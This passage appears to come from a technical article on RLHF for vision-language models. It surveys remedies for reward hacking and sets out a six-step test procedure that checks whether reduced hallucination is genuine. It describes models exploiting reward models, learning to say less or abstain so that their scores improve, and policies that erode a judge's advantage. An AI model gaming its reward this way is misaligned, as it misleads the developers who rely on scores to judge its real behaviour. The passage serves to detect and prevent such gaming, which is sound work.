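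Researchers have since looked for stronger safeguards, again mostly with text-only models. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in probability. In the table, Rényi divergence rises as the responses become rarer, so limiting it would block the exploit. They prove that such a limit keeps the reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, and their experiments show less reward inflation than with KL. Rényi divergence of order 2 is closely related to the chi-squared penalty in the section on theoretical guarantees, so it also makes rare correct responses harder to learn.

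Another option is a form of the pessimism described in the section on theoretical guarantees. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive an adjusted reward from the KL-regularised objective:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average runs over the reward model's uncertainty. If a response is equally likely to deserve 0 or 1, the adjusted reward is 0.38 at β = 1 and 0.07 at β = 0.1. A weaker KL penalty therefore comes with more caution about the reward. Like the other pessimistic methods, it does not correct a reward model that is confidently wrong.

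*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) discourages large gradients during training instead of using a KL penalty. This worked better than a KL penalty in most of the paper's tests, especially with weaker reward models. Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh feedback as the policy changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reports that this slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

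A KL penalty is safest for reducing hallucination when it is one of several limits. Developers can save checkpoints at increasing KL divergence, score each with a judge that was not used in training, and keep the highest-scoring one, which may well not be the last.

### A test procedure

The following checks compare a trained model with the model it started from. Their order matters because a fault in an early check can invalidate the later ones.

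1. Use a separate judge. The judge should come from a different model family than the one that supplied the reward, and any list of objects should differ too, such as AMBER's for a model trained on COCO's. People should check a sample of the trained model's responses, including ones the judge passed, and estimate its false alarms and its misses separately. High accuracy on a fixed test set is not enough. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes judges that reasoned before scoring and did better on validation data, but whose advantage shrank or reversed when policies trained against them.

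2. Compare hallucination at equal recall. Lee's stopping curve costs one extra run of the untrained model, and a prompt asking for a brief description gives a second baseline. It helps to count distinct objects, so that repetition cannot lower the rate. If the trained model is no better than the shortened descriptions, it has probably learned to say less. Attributes and relations need their own test.

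3. Remove the image, then swap it. Accuracy should fall sharply when a grey rectangle replaces the image. A harder version uses two similar photographs with different correct answers and gives credit only if the model gets both right. Removing the test image does not show where the improvement came from, as explained earlier. That requires training a second copy on grey images with the same reward.

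4. Report the abstention rate. Suppose the original model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, while the trained model gets 60 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 30. Its errors have halved, but it also gives 20 fewer correct answers. Abstaining on 30 questions at random would have left 56 right and 14 wrong, so the model is only slightly better than chance at choosing when to abstain. Refusals of harmless requests belong in a separate count, as do corrections of false premises, which are answers and not abstentions.

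5. Test general ability on tasks that the reward did not cover, including diagrams, reading text in images and ordinary questions. Lee found no significant change in any of the four checkpoints on MMStar, a general test with 1,500 multiple-choice questions. But the untrained model scored only 32.9%, so it had little to lose, and the interval for RLAIF-V still allowed a drop of 1.2 points. A test on which the original model does well is more likely to reveal damage.

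6. Give confidence intervals for differences between models. For a hallucination rate of 35%, the 95% margin is about 4.2 points either way on 500 images and 3.0 on AMBER's 1,004. Testing both models on the same images and resampling those images usually gives a narrower interval for the difference. If the comparison involves a fitted setting, such as Lee's *b*, each resample should fit it again. Borderline results need particular care. When Lee processed the untrained model's images in batches of 16 instead of 32, the interval for CSR's remaining improvement moved from just including zero to just excluding it. Resampling images also leaves out variation between training runs, so developers should repeat the training itself with several random seeds.
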